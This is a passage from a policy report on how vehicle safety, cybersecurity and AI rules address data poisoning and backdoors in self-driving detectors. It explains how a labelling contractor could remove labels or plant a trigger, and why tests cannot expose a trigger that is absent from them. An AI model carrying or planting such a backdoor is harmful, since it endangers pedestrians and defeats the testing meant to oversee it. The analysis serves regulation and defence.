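Outside suppliers, such as the labelling companies whose errors Kang and colleagues found, are even harder to assess. NHTSA asks for the manufacturer of the faulty component on its recall form, but labelling companies don't make components, so readers of these filings cannot tell whether such a company was involved.

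Developers may have controls that they haven't published, because a company has good reasons to keep its security measures private. But without helping an attacker much, a company could disclose what share of its labels comes from contractors, whether it logs every change to a label, and whether it can trace a software release to the exact data used to train it. The last point matters most after a crash, because nobody can examine a training set that the developer has overwritten.

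### Cybersecurity rules

UN Regulation No. 155 is the main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity. The EU and Japan apply it, but the US does not. To get a new type of vehicle approved, a manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cyber risks, including risks from suppliers, during development, in production and on the road.

An annex to the regulation lists threats that manufacturers must consider, such as employees who abuse their access to company servers and attackers who tamper with software updates. The list does not include poisoned training data, but manufacturers must also consider other relevant threats, so an approval authority could reasonably ask about poisoning. Whether anyone raises the issue depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment and how closely the authority examines it.

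The regulation also requires vehicles to support forensic analysis of attempted and successful attacks. This helps with attacks on a car's internal network, such as the delayed sensor messages in Shahriar and colleagues' tests. It helps much less with poisoning, because most of the evidence is in the training set, not the car.

Many manufacturers use the ISO/SAE 21434 standard to meet the UN requirements. Engineers identify what needs protection, work out how someone could attack it, and rate both the possible harm and the feasibility of the attack. They can rate feasibility by the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and access the attacker needs. By that method, deleting labels would be difficult for a stranger but fairly easy for a labelling contractor. However, the standard covers electrical and electronic systems in the vehicle, and a contractor's labelling software is outside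 the vehicle. A careful team would still include that software, but a team that reads the standard narrowly might not.

### Safety standards

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. A typical example is a detector that works as designed but does not recognise an unusual object. The failure to predict the pedestrian's path in Tempe is another example, and Waymo's collisions with chains probably are too. Under the standard, developers should look for such situations, including ones not yet identified, and reduce the risk they pose.

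ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity standards. A missing label therefore comes under ISO 21448 if an annotator overlooked the car, and under ISO/SAE 21434 if the annotator deleted its box on purpose. The two cases look the same in the dataset. If separate teams handle the two standards, the safety team may correct the label as a mistake without telling the security team, which may never look at labels itself.

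ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies most directly to training data. It covers AI in road vehicles and treats a dataset as something that engineers specify, design, check and maintain, much like software. A developer who follows it should have records of what each dataset is for, where it came from and how people labelled it, which would help trace poisoned scans to their source. But the document is mainly about errors and weaknesses in AI systems, so a team could follow it carefully without considering what a dishonest supplier might do. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

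Under UL 4600, whose drafting Koopman led, the developer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use, and an independent assessor examines it. The standard covers machine learning and its data but doesn't set a pass mark for a detector. This flexibility helps address poisoning, because an assessor can ask why the developer trusts a particular data supplier. It also makes the result depend heavily on the assessor, since one who doesn't think of backdoors may accept high test scores as sufficient evidence.

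### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components.

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to AI that serves as a safety component of a type-approved car, such as a self-driving car's detector. Article 2 exempts AI in products covered by certain older EU laws, listed in Annex I, from most of the Act. These include the laws on the type approval of motor vehicles, under which authorities approve a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell it.

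The Act could still apply indirectly. Articles 107 and 109 amend the vehicle laws so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed rules for such AI. Those requirements include Article 15 and the data quality rules in Article 10. Until the Commission writes them into vehicle rules, a carmaker's duty to guard against poisoning comes mainly from Regulation 155, which does not mention poisoning.

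This arrangement is sensible because it spares carmakers two overlapping approval systems. However, it also means that the clearest legal text on data poisoning doesn't directly cover self-driving cars, where poisoning could kill people.

### US federal rules and the UN regulation on automated driving

The US has no approval stage for regulators to review training data. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in through investigations and recalls if it suspects a defect. In September 2026, the Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles, but according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026), the strategy creates no new binding obligations.

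NHTSA is working on minimum performance standards for automated driving. It is still preparing an advance notice, the step in which it seeks public comment before drafting a rule, so binding standards are probably years away. Its work on lighting is further along. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) describes an October proposal that would set requirements for optional cyan lamps to identify automated vehicles.

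NHTSA is also preparing new voluntary guidance. Mondaq expects it to cover topics including remote operation, software updates and safety management. Training data is not among the topics listed, though a section on safety management could cover it.

The UN has developed a global technical regulation on automated driving, dated 2026, which NHTSA helped shape. The draft combined driving tests with a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring of vehicles in service. An authority could use the audit and the safety case to ask about data suppliers. A global technical regulation does not bind manufacturers until a country adopts it into its own law.

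### Good test scores and hidden backdoors

Most of these rules rely partly on test results. Suppose a detector misses a share *p*₀ of ordinary pedestrians and a share *p*ₜ of pedestrians near a trigger, and the trigger appears with a share *r* of the pedestrians in the test. The measured miss rate is

$$p = (1-r)\,p_0 + r\,p_t$$

If *p*₀ is 1%, *p*ₜ is 90% and one pedestrian in 100,000 is near the trigger, the test gives 1.0009%, which no developer would notice is different from 1%. If the attacker has not yet placed the trigger anywhere, *r* is zero and the test cannot measure *p*ₜ, however large the test is.

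A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of *p*₀, which is valuable because ordinary misses are far more common than triggered ones, but it does not close the gap. NHTSA wants its future tests to be objective and repeatable, which is fair to manufacturers. But an attacker could read a published test and choose a trigger that does not appear in it.

No number of passed tests can prove that a detector has no backdoor. A developer can only make a backdoor less likely, by limiting who can alter the data, keeping records of changes and testing the detector with many unusual objects. None of the rules described here specifies how much of this evidence is enough.

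Even a fault with a known trigger can be hard to remove. After the school-bus recall, Waymo knew it had to test how its cars responded to a stopped bus with flashing red lights. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had failed, because Waymo's cars had continued to pass stopped buses. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.
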